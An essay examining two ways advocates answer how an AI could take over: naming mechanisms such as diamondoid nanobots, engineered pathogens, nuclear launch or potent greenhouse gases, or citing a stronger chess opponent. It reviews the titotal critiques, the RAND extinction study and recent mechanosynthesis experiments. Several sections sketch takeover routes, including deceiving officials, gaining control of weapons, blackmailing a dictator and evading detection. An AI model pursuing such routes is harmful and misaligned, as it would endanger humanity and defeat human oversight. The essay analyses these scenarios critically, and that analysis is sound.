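# How would an AI take over? Naming a mechanism versus arguing from a stronger opponent

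## What are the two ways of answering "how would an AI take over?"

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Some AI researchers and campaigners consider it a serious danger. When they say so in public, listeners tend to ask how it would happen. The question is fair, because an AI is a program with no body or army, and people own the computers it runs on.

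Speakers usually answer in one of two ways. The named-mechanism answer is a specific physical or social route by which an AI could take over or kill people, such as an engineered pathogen or the manipulation of people who control weapons. The unpredictable-opponent answer is that anyone can foresee that a more capable opponent will win, even without being able to foresee its moves. Speakers generally illustrate this second answer with a game of chess against a much stronger player.

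The opponent in both cases is a superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The mathematician I. J. Good had already defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1964 as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) revisits this passage.

People often conflate AI takeover with human extinction, which is a stronger claim. A commenter on shanzson's *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, a blog post about an interview with AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, pointed out that an AI could take over and still keep almost everyone alive, with decent but strange and powerless lives.

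In practice, speakers mix the two answers. Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss the question at length in *Will AI Kill Us All?*. Jon Bateman hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the problem since before most of today's AI companies existed. Bateman observed that when early humans rose to power, no smarter rival was watching them, ready to shut them down. An AI would have to rise under close scrutiny, and Bateman asked, "How would it do that?"

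Soares granted that the scrutiny gives humanity more of a chance, but argued that people get only one try at controlling an AI that is strong enough to win. Bateman asked why police and intelligence services couldn't treat an escaped AI like a cartel or a terrorist group. Soares responded by describing a mechanism, an AI that understands genetics well enough to design its own biological material. Soares also recalled that people used to assure the institute that nobody would ever let an AI onto the internet, and that companies then connected their AIs as soon as they could. At another point, Soares compared planning a defence against superintelligence to people in 1800 planning to fight a modern army. In one interview, then, Soares named a mechanism, appealed to an unpredictable opponent and added a point about human incompetence that belongs to neither answer.

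### Three questions in one word

The question "how would an AI take over?" is hard to answer partly because it can mean at least three things. The person asking may want to know whether takeover is possible, how likely it is, or what anyone should do about it.

Someone who cannot see any path from a computer to the physical world is asking whether a takeover is possible. A single credible mechanism, even a far-fetched one, is enough to show that it is. It does little for a listener who is asking how likely a takeover is. That depends on three steps: somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to end up acting against human wishes, and it then has to win. If a listener puts the chance of the first at 50% and the chance of the second, given the first, at 20%, the chance of takeover by this route is 10% even if victory is then certain. The chess comparison bears only on the last step.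 A December 2025 Lawfare review of the book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky frames that step as the question of who would win if a superintelligence did enter into conflict with all 8.3 billion people alive, which assumes that the first two steps have already happened.

Yampolskiy's version of the unpredictable-opponent answer shows how easily the claim that an AI could kill us blurs into the claim that it would. According to shanzson, Yampolskiy compared humanity to a dog trying to work out how its owner could kill it. The dog might think of biting, but would never think of most of the means a human has. The comparison vividly illustrates the limits of imagination, but most owners don't want to kill their dogs, and it gives no reason why this one would. One commenter accepted several of Yampolskiy's arguments but objected to the step from "can kill us" to "will kill us".

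Kornetzke (2026) extends the objection in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, arguing that if a superintelligence has strategies people cannot imagine, some of them presumably don't involve killing anyone. It could negotiate, use deterrence, leave Earth for the resources of the solar system, or make itself indispensable or impossible to control. I think this is a good objection to confident predictions of extinction but a weaker one to predictions of takeover, because an AI that had made itself impossible to control might well have taken over already.

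The two answers lead to different responses to the third question, what to do. With a named mechanism, people know what to guard, but if nobody can foresee the opponent's moves, the options are cruder, chiefly not building it or making sure it never becomes an opponent. Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of the same book, answers the three questions separately. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, is less persuaded that it certainly would, and holds that nobody should build one whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. That last conclusion depends on the range starting at 10%, and a reader who puts the probability at one in a million has no reason to accept it.

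On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave a short abstract answer, then said that a better one would depend on what the host wanted to know: how AIs get smarter, why they would want strange things, or why that would lead them to kill people.

### Some route, or this route

The general claim in this debate is that a superintelligence could take over by at least one route. Showing that a particular route works would prove this claim, but showing that the route fails would not disprove it, because another might work. Similarly, if a spectator at a chess game says "White can win from here" and then suggests a losing line, White may still have a winning one.

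But the spectator has also lost a piece of evidence, and anyone who believed in the win only because of that line now has no reason to believe in it. Likewise, a speaker who rests the whole case on one mechanism has no case left if that mechanism fails. The unpredictable-opponent answer avoids this problem by arguing for the general claim directly from the opponent's ability, but the case then depends entirely on that ability.

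A lower-bound example is meant to make the argument concrete without making it depend on one mechanism. The speaker describes a route as the least that a superintelligence could do, without predicting that it would choose that route. The reasoning is that if a human can think of this route, a better thinker can find one at least as good. Yudkowsky has used molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely) in this way.

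The term "lower bound" comes from mathematics. To show that a number is large, someone may prove that it is at least 5. If the proof contains an error, the number could still be 5 or 500, but the proof establishes no bound. A lower-bound example therefore has to be feasible but need not be likely. Objecting that no AI would bother with such an odd plan misses the example's purpose. If a critic shows that the plan is physically impossible, however, the example no longer establishes a bound, and the speaker needs another example or another argument.

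### Why either answer can fail with an audience

Speakers who decline to give an example argue that a superintelligence would know which routes people anticipate and would hide its preparations for those, and that people would probably notice any other route too late. The first part assumes that the hiding succeeds, which is part of what a sceptic doubts. The refusal also sounds like a cop-out to someone who already suspects that the danger is imaginary, because the speaker claims that everyone may die, cannot describe one way it might happen, and asks to be trusted anyway.

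Giving examples brings a different problem, because reasonable people respond by proposing a fix for each danger. They might suggest tighter laboratory rules to prevent the release of a pathogen, keeping weapons off the internet to prevent missiles from being hacked, and a ban on robot armies. Legislators might put all three measures in a bill and consider the matter closed. Each measure could be worth having, but a complex system has many weak points, and an intelligent adversary looks for the ones that remain. The discussion then becomes a cycle of new examples and new fixes.

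The obvious fix is to give an example and add that the list is incomplete. That works on the page and in a long conversation, but less well in a short video clip, where an editor can keep the pathogen example and cut the caveat. Quirk saw a related risk even for people reading a whole book, who may fixate on the implausibility of one scenario and forget that only one of many routes has to succeed. The chess comparison appeals to advocates partly because it is short and names no specific mechanism that listeners could suggest ways to block.

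### How chess entered the argument

The idea behind the comparison came from fiction. Vernor Vinge was a mathematics professor and science fiction writer. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* to 1987. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces a passage from the collection in which Vinge recalled trying to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Campbell's remark was about an author's limits. Vinge drew a bleak lesson from it, that once greater intelligences exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding.

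Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what the result will be. The entry explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds superior to their own.

Yudkowsky had worked out that idea in two essays from 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he explained that even he, by his own account a very weak chess player, could predict that former world champion Garry Kasparov would win a game, though predicting Kasparov's every move would require playing at least as well as Kasparov. *Belief in Intelligence* adds the example of a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, who can't guess the turns but can count on the destination. Yudkowsky was explaining what it means to believe that someone is intelligent, and did not argue in either essay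 that an AI would defeat humanity. He also stated that predicting Kasparov's result depends on knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve, which everybody does.

In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky used the comparison as a warning. He predicted "a total loss" for humanity against an opposed superhuman intelligence, and likened this to "a 10-year-old trying to play chess against Stockfish 15", a chess program far stronger than any human. He also compared it to the 11th century fighting the 21st and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. His next paragraph named a mechanism, a route from the internet through commercial biology laboratories to artificial life or molecular manufacturing, which gave readers particular steps to dispute.

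Yudkowsky's six-minute TED talk the same year did not name a mechanism. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he told the audience that he could not say exactly how they would lose to Stockfish at chess, "but I can predict who wins the game". He expected an AI to find strategies and technologies that would kill people quickly and reliably, but he specified none. Afterwards, the host first asked him to describe one or two possibilities anyway. Yudkowsky repeated the chess point and added that 11th-century builders given plans for an air conditioner would still be surprised by the cold air. He then sketched some routes, from extreme persuasion to synthetic biology. The host took these as stand-ins for something more devious, which is roughly how lower-bound examples are meant to be understood.

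Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses the distinction as one between easy and hard calls. In the passages that Quirk quotes, the book describes predicting that a superintelligence could defeat humanity as "a very easy call" and predicting which angle it would use as "a hard call". It also counts Stockfish beating the reader at chess as an easy call. The book acknowledges that easy calls can be wrong. One of its examples is Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash in which her death would have seemed a safe prediction.

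The book's online supplement has a fuller version, now with Stockfish 17. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the smarter AIs are, the harder their actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". That wording keeps the condition from 2008 in a reduced form. Under it, we can be confident that an AI will reach its destination without knowing what that destination is.

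Chess was still part of the public argument about AI in 2026. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presents a video in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research and a strong player himself, explains why he worries about AI going rogue and describes how AI handled chess. Kasparov draws a different lesson from losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI* (2026), he complains of "increasingly fevered rhetoric" and calls for a positive vision of the technology. His defeat is evidence that a machine can outplay the best human at a game, but it is poor evidence for or against an AI takeover, because Deep Blue had no goals outside chess.

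## What happened when the example was molecular nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky's best-known mechanism comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It lists numbered reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most kinds of mental work, to be lethal. Point 2 opens with the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with some channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". This independence matters because an AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep them alive.

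Yudkowsky then gives molecular nanotechnology as his usual concrete example, because detailed analysis of what it could physically do already exists. In the scenario, an AI with internet access gets people to make biological molecules for it, uses them to build tiny machines, and eventually makes "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the air and kill everyone at once. He calls this his "lower-bound model" and says losing to such an AI would be at least that deadly.

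Point 2 contains little other support for the general claim, so the example ends up doing most of the persuading.

Yudkowsky also mocks earlier critics. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence of the chain. In a version of the scenario that Yudkowsky was already telling by about 2013, the superintelligence began by solving this problem. Critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could do that without planet-sized supercomputers. Then AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to predict protein shapes with very high accuracy. Yudkowsky remarks that "for some odd reason" one hears the objection less now.

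He is right that the critics picked a step that looked impossibly hard, and that an AI far short of superintelligence managed it. But predicting a protein's shape is a different task from designing a molecular factory. AlphaFold 2 also learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a comparable collection of working nanomachines for an AI to learn from.

### Why diamond?

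The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea of molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and developed it in a 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*. Chemists ordinarily mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide until they react. Drexler wanted machines that would hold reactive fragments and press them into place one by one, a process researchers call mechanosynthesis. *The future of nanotechnology*, a Physics World feature from the 2000s, describes proposed robot factories, probes and vehicles made of tiny cogs, gears and bearings. If such a factory could copy itself, one would become two, then four, and soon a vast number.

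Drexler's best argument was that living cells already contain molecular machines. Muscles run on molecular motors, and ribosomes assemble proteins piece by piece from instructions in DNA. Evolution was limited to soft materials and accidental changes, so Drexler reasoned that engineers with better materials and the freedom to plan ought to do better. Cells prove that self-copying molecular machinery can exist, but not that anyone can build a better kind.

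Diamond was attractive because it is stiff. At ordinary temperatures everything at this scale shakes constantly, and a floppy arm can't reliably put an atom in a chosen spot. In diamond, strong bonds to four neighbours hold each carbon atom firmly in position. Chemists use the word "diamondoid" for a family of small cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, such as adamantane. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology use it more loosely, for almost any strong and stiff material at that scale, including sapphire, which contains no carbon.

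The Physics World feature accepts that Drexler's design breaks no law of physics, but predicts that constant shaking would ruin the close tolerances that gears need and that strong surface forces would make moving parts stick together. Biology makes use of the shaking and stickiness that Drexler's machines would have to overcome. The feature ranks his approach as "the least likely to deliver results" of the available routes to advanced nanotechnology. It also plays down "grey goo", Drexler's name for runaway self-copying machines that consume the living world, because billions of years of evolution have already tuned living things to the physics of the nanoscale.

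### What titotal found

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal investigated what diamondoid bacteria were and how close anyone was to making them. Titotal simulates nanoscale materials for a living but is not a specialist in mechanosynthesis, so consulted Philip Moriarty, an experimental physicist at the University of Nottingham.

The phrase was Yudkowsky's. Titotal found no matches for it in Google Scholar, and the earliest use online was a tweet from 15 September 2021. Almost every later use quoted Yudkowsky directly or indirectly. Titotal guessed that he coined it to make nanobots feel more real, and thought this was a serious mistake, because the phrase sounds like an established scientific term and a listener who looks it up and finds nothing will assume somebody made it up.

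Molecular nanotechnology did have real research behind it. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had built on Drexler's theory, started a project to make a nanofactory out of diamond-like materials. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures, then run many assembly operations in parallel, and finally build the factory. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

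Nearly all of the project's published work was theoretical. Titotal went through one paper in detail, about the modest goal of placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to hold its cargo by forming a chemical bond with it, then break that bond to let go. Titotal compared this to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away.

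The simulated tool was a diamond-like cage that held the carbon pair by two atoms of either germanium or silicon. Lowering it was easy, because the system lost about 3 electronvolts of energy once the carbon bonded to the surface. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a machine could supply by force. But pulling could break the wrong bonds, because tearing the carbon back off the surface took about 1 electronvolt less than leaving it there. Placement failed in four of five simulation runs with germanium and in every run with silicon. Two tools could also fuse, or one could pull hydrogen off another and become useless.

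A later paper disputed this result with a more advanced simulation, in which the germanium tool left the carbon behind every time. Titotal doubted that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but admitted not knowing enough about that kind of simulation to judge. A commenter suggested that the first paper had neglected the energy of vibrating atoms, which might change the result. So the calculations left it unclear whether even this step would work.

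Moriarty led the only experimental team on the project. He had started as a critic, and in 2004 called even the basic carbon-placing reaction "practically near-impossible", but he supported the attempt and joined it. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with only a few blurry images of the surface. Their microscope needed a tip that was sharp down to the last atom, and tips often get damaged. On silicon, an experimenter can repair the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to repair the tip on a metal sample and then return it to the diamond. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether a carbon pair had attached to the surface. They moved to silicon and got a tiny mechanical switch to work.

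Titotal concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty added that nobody had yet used this kind of microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. Titotal also found a 1999 forecast in which Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010".

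The 60-year estimate is about human researchers working at their 2023 pace, while Yudkowsky's claim was about a superintelligence. Titotal did discuss AI, but mostly over the following decade and on the assumption that it would not rapidly improve itself. The estimate therefore can't refute the lower bound. The investigation does undermine Yudkowsky's reason for choosing this example, which was that existing analysis had already shown what the technology could do. That analysis existed, but researchers had barely tested it experimentally, and the experimenters had got stuck trying to see the surface.

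### How critics used the example

In a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres wrote that the arguments for extinction had once seemed somewhat convincing, but that nobody could say how an AGI would actually kill everyone. Torres quoted three scenarios, ending with the diamondoid bacteria, and asked whether they made sense or sounded like "utter madness". According to titotal, Torres also called the bacteria "patently ridiculous" and cited them as a reason to dismiss AI risk.

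Torres also rejected the answer that a stronger opponent is unpredictable. If a superintelligence is so clever that its technology would look like magic to us, Torres argues in the Truthdig essay, then anything goes, and perhaps the magic doesn't kill us. This leaves an advocate with very little to say, because Torres dismisses a mechanism as nonsense if it is named and as magic if it isn't. Torres doesn't identify a step in the nanotechnology scenario that fails. Sounding mad is a reason to ask for evidence, but it is only weak evidence against the scenario. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly used diamondoid bacteria as an example of how unreal talk about the future can feel, but he thought that such things might still happen.

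Titotal was much more careful. When a commenter complained that the post was mostly beside the point because it said little about superintelligence, titotal replied that the post examined one proposed method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. Titotal then asked what could count as evidence that a superintelligence couldn't do something, if the physical difficulty of doing it didn't. Defenders need an answer to that. Other commenters used the story of a sinking ship to argue over how much a failed example should count.

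Critics have also cited the old forecast. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) opens its attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book with a list of failed predictions, including one that nanotechnology would emerge and kill everyone by 2010. The 1999 passage that titotal quotes gives a date only for the technology's arrival. That date was still wrong, which is fair evidence about Yudkowsky's record on timing but has little bearing on what a superintelligence could build.

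### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky commented under titotal's post that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons.

Titotal thought the new term was worse. Covalent bonds are the most common kind in organic chemistry, and every bacterium is full of them, so the term doesn't distinguish the imagined machines from ordinary bacteria. It also doesn't give curious readers anything useful to search for.

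A few weeks later titotal wrote a second post about a claim that Yudkowsky had been repeating for some 15 years, including after his TED talk. In various wordings, Yudkowsky had contrasted strong, covalently bonded machines with proteins, which he said were held together by van der Waals forces (very weak attractions between molecules), or "static cling". By titotal's figures, breaking covalent bonds typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole (a standard count of bonds), compared with around 10 for hydrogen bonds and 4 or less for van der Waals forces. But covalent bonds join the whole chain of a protein. Hydrogen bonds then hold neighbouring stretches of the chain together, and a mixture of forces, including further covalent bonds in some proteins, holds the chain in its final shape.

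Yudkowsky replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. He was trying to explain to people who know no chemistry why flesh is weaker than diamond. He added that evolution misses designs an engineer could reach because it can't easily make several changes at once, and that it has produced the freely rotating wheel only about three times. He retracted one version of the claim, that biology "sticks to" ionic bonds and static cling, because the lignin that strengthens wood is a counterexample.

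Other scientists were split. A protein engineer agreed that the statement was literally false, but liked the analogy and had immediately understood what Yudkowsky meant. An organic chemist broadly agreed with titotal, but pointed out that many weak bonds acting together can be stronger than one covalent bond, so counting bonds is of limited use for judging strength. The chemist also noted that load-bearing proteins, such as the collagen in tendons, have continuous covalent strands running through them.

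Titotal was right about the wording, and Yudkowsky was right that diamond is harder than flesh, but hardness may not help a molecular machine. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, bend as they weakly grip other molecules and then release them. A machine with only strong bonds would have trouble letting go of the molecules it was putting in place.

Titotal worried most that such mistakes would drive away people who know some chemistry, or who check what they hear, because they would decide that the speaker was talking nonsense. People who accept anything that sounds scientific would stay, and over time the movement would fill up with those least able to correct it. This is plausible, and one commenter with a chemistry degree agreed that Yudkowsky had probably misunderstood the subject. But titotal had no figures on who had actually left, and the protein engineer noticed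 the error and stayed sympathetic. The mistake was also easy to avoid. When Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could write a correct version for the general public, titotal did it in two sentences, explaining that proteins are long chains that fold up and are held in place by various forces, some of them weak, while Drexler's machines could be dense crystals with no weak links.

### Could a million superintelligences do it?

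Titotal had a more productive exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Kokotajlo accepted that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce atomically precise factories in our lifetimes. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could work out how to build them within a few years. He thought that if they needed ten years or more, they would probably find a better way to take over.

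Kokotajlo began with whether a general-purpose, self-copying nanofactory is physically possible, and put this at about 80% for diamondoid and 95% for any material at all. If it is possible, he argued, a galaxy-wide civilisation of superintelligences could surely build one in a million years, so the remaining question is how much research it would take. He suggested spreading the uncertainty about that amount across many factors of ten, then asking how many of those factors a million superintelligences could cover. He thought they were more likely to run short of experimental data or computing power than of clever ideas. He ended with what he called a wild guess, about 50% for some very powerful nanofactory-like thing and about 5% for a diamondoid one, so even as a defender of the scenario he put most of the probability on other materials.

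Titotal partly agreed, and was over 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but had no idea how impressive. Titotal put the probability for diamondoid between 0 and 10%, because a single unworkable step would make the whole design fail. Titotal also found the comparison with a galactic civilisation misleading, because such a civilisation can cover a planet with automated laboratories, while an AI on Earth would have to get them built first.

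Titotal argued that experiments were the bottleneck, an objection that applies to much more than nanotechnology. If the AI hires people to do the laboratory work, the work goes at human speed. To do without people, it needs a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo answered that people could just do the physical work for the AI, and that with an obedient nation at its disposal the laboratory might take a year or two. Titotal asked whether nobody in that nation would tip anyone off, and added that an AI able to prevent this would hardly need nanotechnology.

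This objection weakens the scenario more than the objections about chemistry do. For nanotechnology to be a route to takeover, the AI has to develop it before taking over, and the more human help it needs to do so, the more power it must already have. Kokotajlo said that he had never assumed nanotechnology would come first. That is a reasonable position on the future of technology, but it gives up much of the original example.

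They also disagreed about what history teaches. Kokotajlo argued that titotal's reasoning would have led someone in 1600 to rule out aircraft and moving pictures, because nobody then could see how to build them. Titotal replied that a person in 1600 who said such things were at least 100 years away would have been right. Kokotajlo thought the same person would really have said 5,000 years, because they wouldn't have allowed for research speeding up. He admitted that his 50% had no solid basis and said that titotal's numbers didn't either. Titotal proposed modelling a more mundane case, such as an AI that blackmails the dictator of a small country into funding the research, but neither had the energy to do it.

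Kokotajlo and titotal did agree on terminology. Kokotajlo asked whether it would be better if Yudkowsky just said "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", and titotal vastly preferred that. The phrase is more honest, but it names no material or method, so using it is almost the same kind of argument as the chess comparison.

Objections from chemistry apply even to the vague version. Another online critic considered ways nanobots might outperform living cells and rejected nearly all of them, whatever the nanobots were made of. The critic argued that controlled reactions need flexible molecules like enzymes, that the parts would clump together without water inside, and that assembling diamond needs a vacuum, which something the size of a cell couldn't maintain. One reader replied that many of these problems come from fixing one design choice at a time, such as how the machine carries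 its energy, and that changing several at once might avoid them. The critic still thought an AI might take over by other means.

### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

Titotal had allowed that the research might revive, and it has. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government, now does mechanosynthesis experiments, and Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers with the company. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and maps the atoms using a tiny electric current. The CBN team instead scatters tall molecules on a surface and lowers a flat silicon chip towards them. Each upright molecule acts as a tip that images the chip, and can also add atoms to it or remove them.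 When one molecule is used up, the team moves the chip to a fresh one. This avoids much of the trouble Moriarty had with damaged tips.

In May 2026 the company reported placing carbon atoms on silicon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The team started with a silicon chip with a layer of hydrogen that made its surface unreactive. They knocked off two hydrogen atoms at a chosen spot, lined the spot up with a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, and switched off the voltage. They then pushed the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed, and pulled back. The carbon pair landed as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X, and also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The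 hardest step they reported, completing two such chains side by side, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

The old simulations had trouble determining which bond breaks when the tool pulls away, and the same question arises with the new tool. The new tool is a form of adamantane containing a germanium atom, so it is similar to the simulated tools and is diamondoid in the chemist's sense. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool was very slightly stronger than the bond to the chip. In practice, the bond to the tool usually broke, and the carbon stayed on the chip. The surface is silicon, so this doesn't settle the argument about diamond. But it does show that a process can be reliable in the laboratory even when the calculated bond strengths are nearly equal, which counts somewhat against titotal's pessimism. It also took an experiment to find this out, as titotal would have predicted.

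Placing carbon on bare silicon was less reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, succeeded in 107 of 197 attempts, about 54%, and in many of the others the tool tore a silicon atom out of the chip. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon deliberately, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon. It did so in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above it. The team used the new tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

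After these results, titotal's verdict that the field was dead is out of date. They also go some way towards the three-dimensional building that Moriarty said nobody had achieved, but they are still a very long way from a factory. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody fixes mistakes, a ten-step structure comes out right about half the time and a hundred-step structure about once in a thousand. Correcting errors would help, and Blue and colleagues picked up some stray silicon atoms. But the work happens one molecule at a time, in a vacuum and in extreme cold, inside equipment vastly larger than anything it builds. The cold nearly stops the shaking that Physics World raised as a problem, and an airborne machine would have neither the cold nor the vacuum.

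Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* (2026), an overview that links the experiments to Freitas and Merkle's earlier theory, states that the experiments don't amount to a molecular assembler. Future Timeline (2026) also calls practical applications a distant goal. It quotes Damian Allis, a chemist at the company who had worked on the theory for over 22 years before seeing such results.

AI could shorten the next stage. Titotal and Moriarty had expected machine learning to help sort microscope images, prepare tips and position atoms, and Blue and colleagues mention it as one way to classify their images. Faster analysis wouldn't replace trying each reaction on a real surface, though an AI that designed better tools would need fewer tries. Freitas and Merkle's project had planned to finish its first three stages by 2023, but a version of the first, on silicon instead of diamond, arrived in 2026, forty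 years after Drexler's book.

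## What happened when the examples were pathogens and other known weapons?

Diseases and nuclear weapons exist, so a speaker who names one of them avoids most of the trouble Yudkowsky had with nanotechnology. Advocates have used such examples for years. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) estimates that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and warns that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, has a bioweapon in one of its endings. Critics of these examples usually accept that the weapon would work but doubt that it could kill everyone.

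RAND, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, addressed that doubt in May 2025 in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. In a short popular account for Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer admits that pandemics and nuclear war had always seemed more real to him than AI doom.

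### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. One working scenario would refute the hypothesis, so they looked for one. Only the death of every human counted, which excluded a collapse that left survivors. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would want to kill people.

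This is the named-mechanism approach, applied by a sceptic. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a scenario looks likely to work but has one unresolved step, the hypothesis still stands, even though the danger remains.

The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, because people commonly regard all three as threats to human existence.

Even if an AI used the world's entire nuclear stockpile, more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries, Vermeer expects some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a trade article that quotes the report at length, lists three ways an AI might get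 the weapons launched. A government could give it a part in the decision, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

Some of those constraints are more reliable than others. The number of warheads and the size of the planet limit the damage no matter how clever the attacker is. But governments can weaken the safeguards on launching, and the team's judgement that AI could not cause a launch applied only "at present".

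The pathogen scenario was harder to dismiss. The team thought people or AIs could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread it worldwide. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach and kill them too. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

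Climate change, surprisingly, came closer to refuting the team's hypothesis than plague or nuclear war, the routes people usually name. Ordinary warming, even if an AI sped it up, would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. Although an AI wouldn't need to track down every survivor, it would have to run an enormous chemical industry without anyone working out what it was for.

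### Why 99.99% is not enough

Vermeer pointed out that a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thought that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of people.

The calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If 1% of people avoid it, 83 million survive no matter how deadly it is, so the team worried more about isolated communities than about lethality.

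It may also make survival look too easy. One survivor in 10,000 means five people in a town of 50,000, and 830,000 people scattered like that are much worse off than a single country of the same size. The team partly acknowledged this. In passages that The Sociable quotes, they warned that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that a capable attacker might well combine several methods, so no single method would need to be as lethal. But their verdicts mostly treat the three threats one at a time.

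### Four things an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally.

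The list is a better argument against fears about an AI like today's than against fears about a superintelligence, which would by definition be very good at deceiving people and breaking into computer systems. But even a superintelligence would need robots, power stations and factories to operate without people. In the pathogen scenario, the team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A pathogen is a more believable weapon than the tiny machines in Yudkowsky's scenario, but those machines would also replace human industry, so the AI could keep running.

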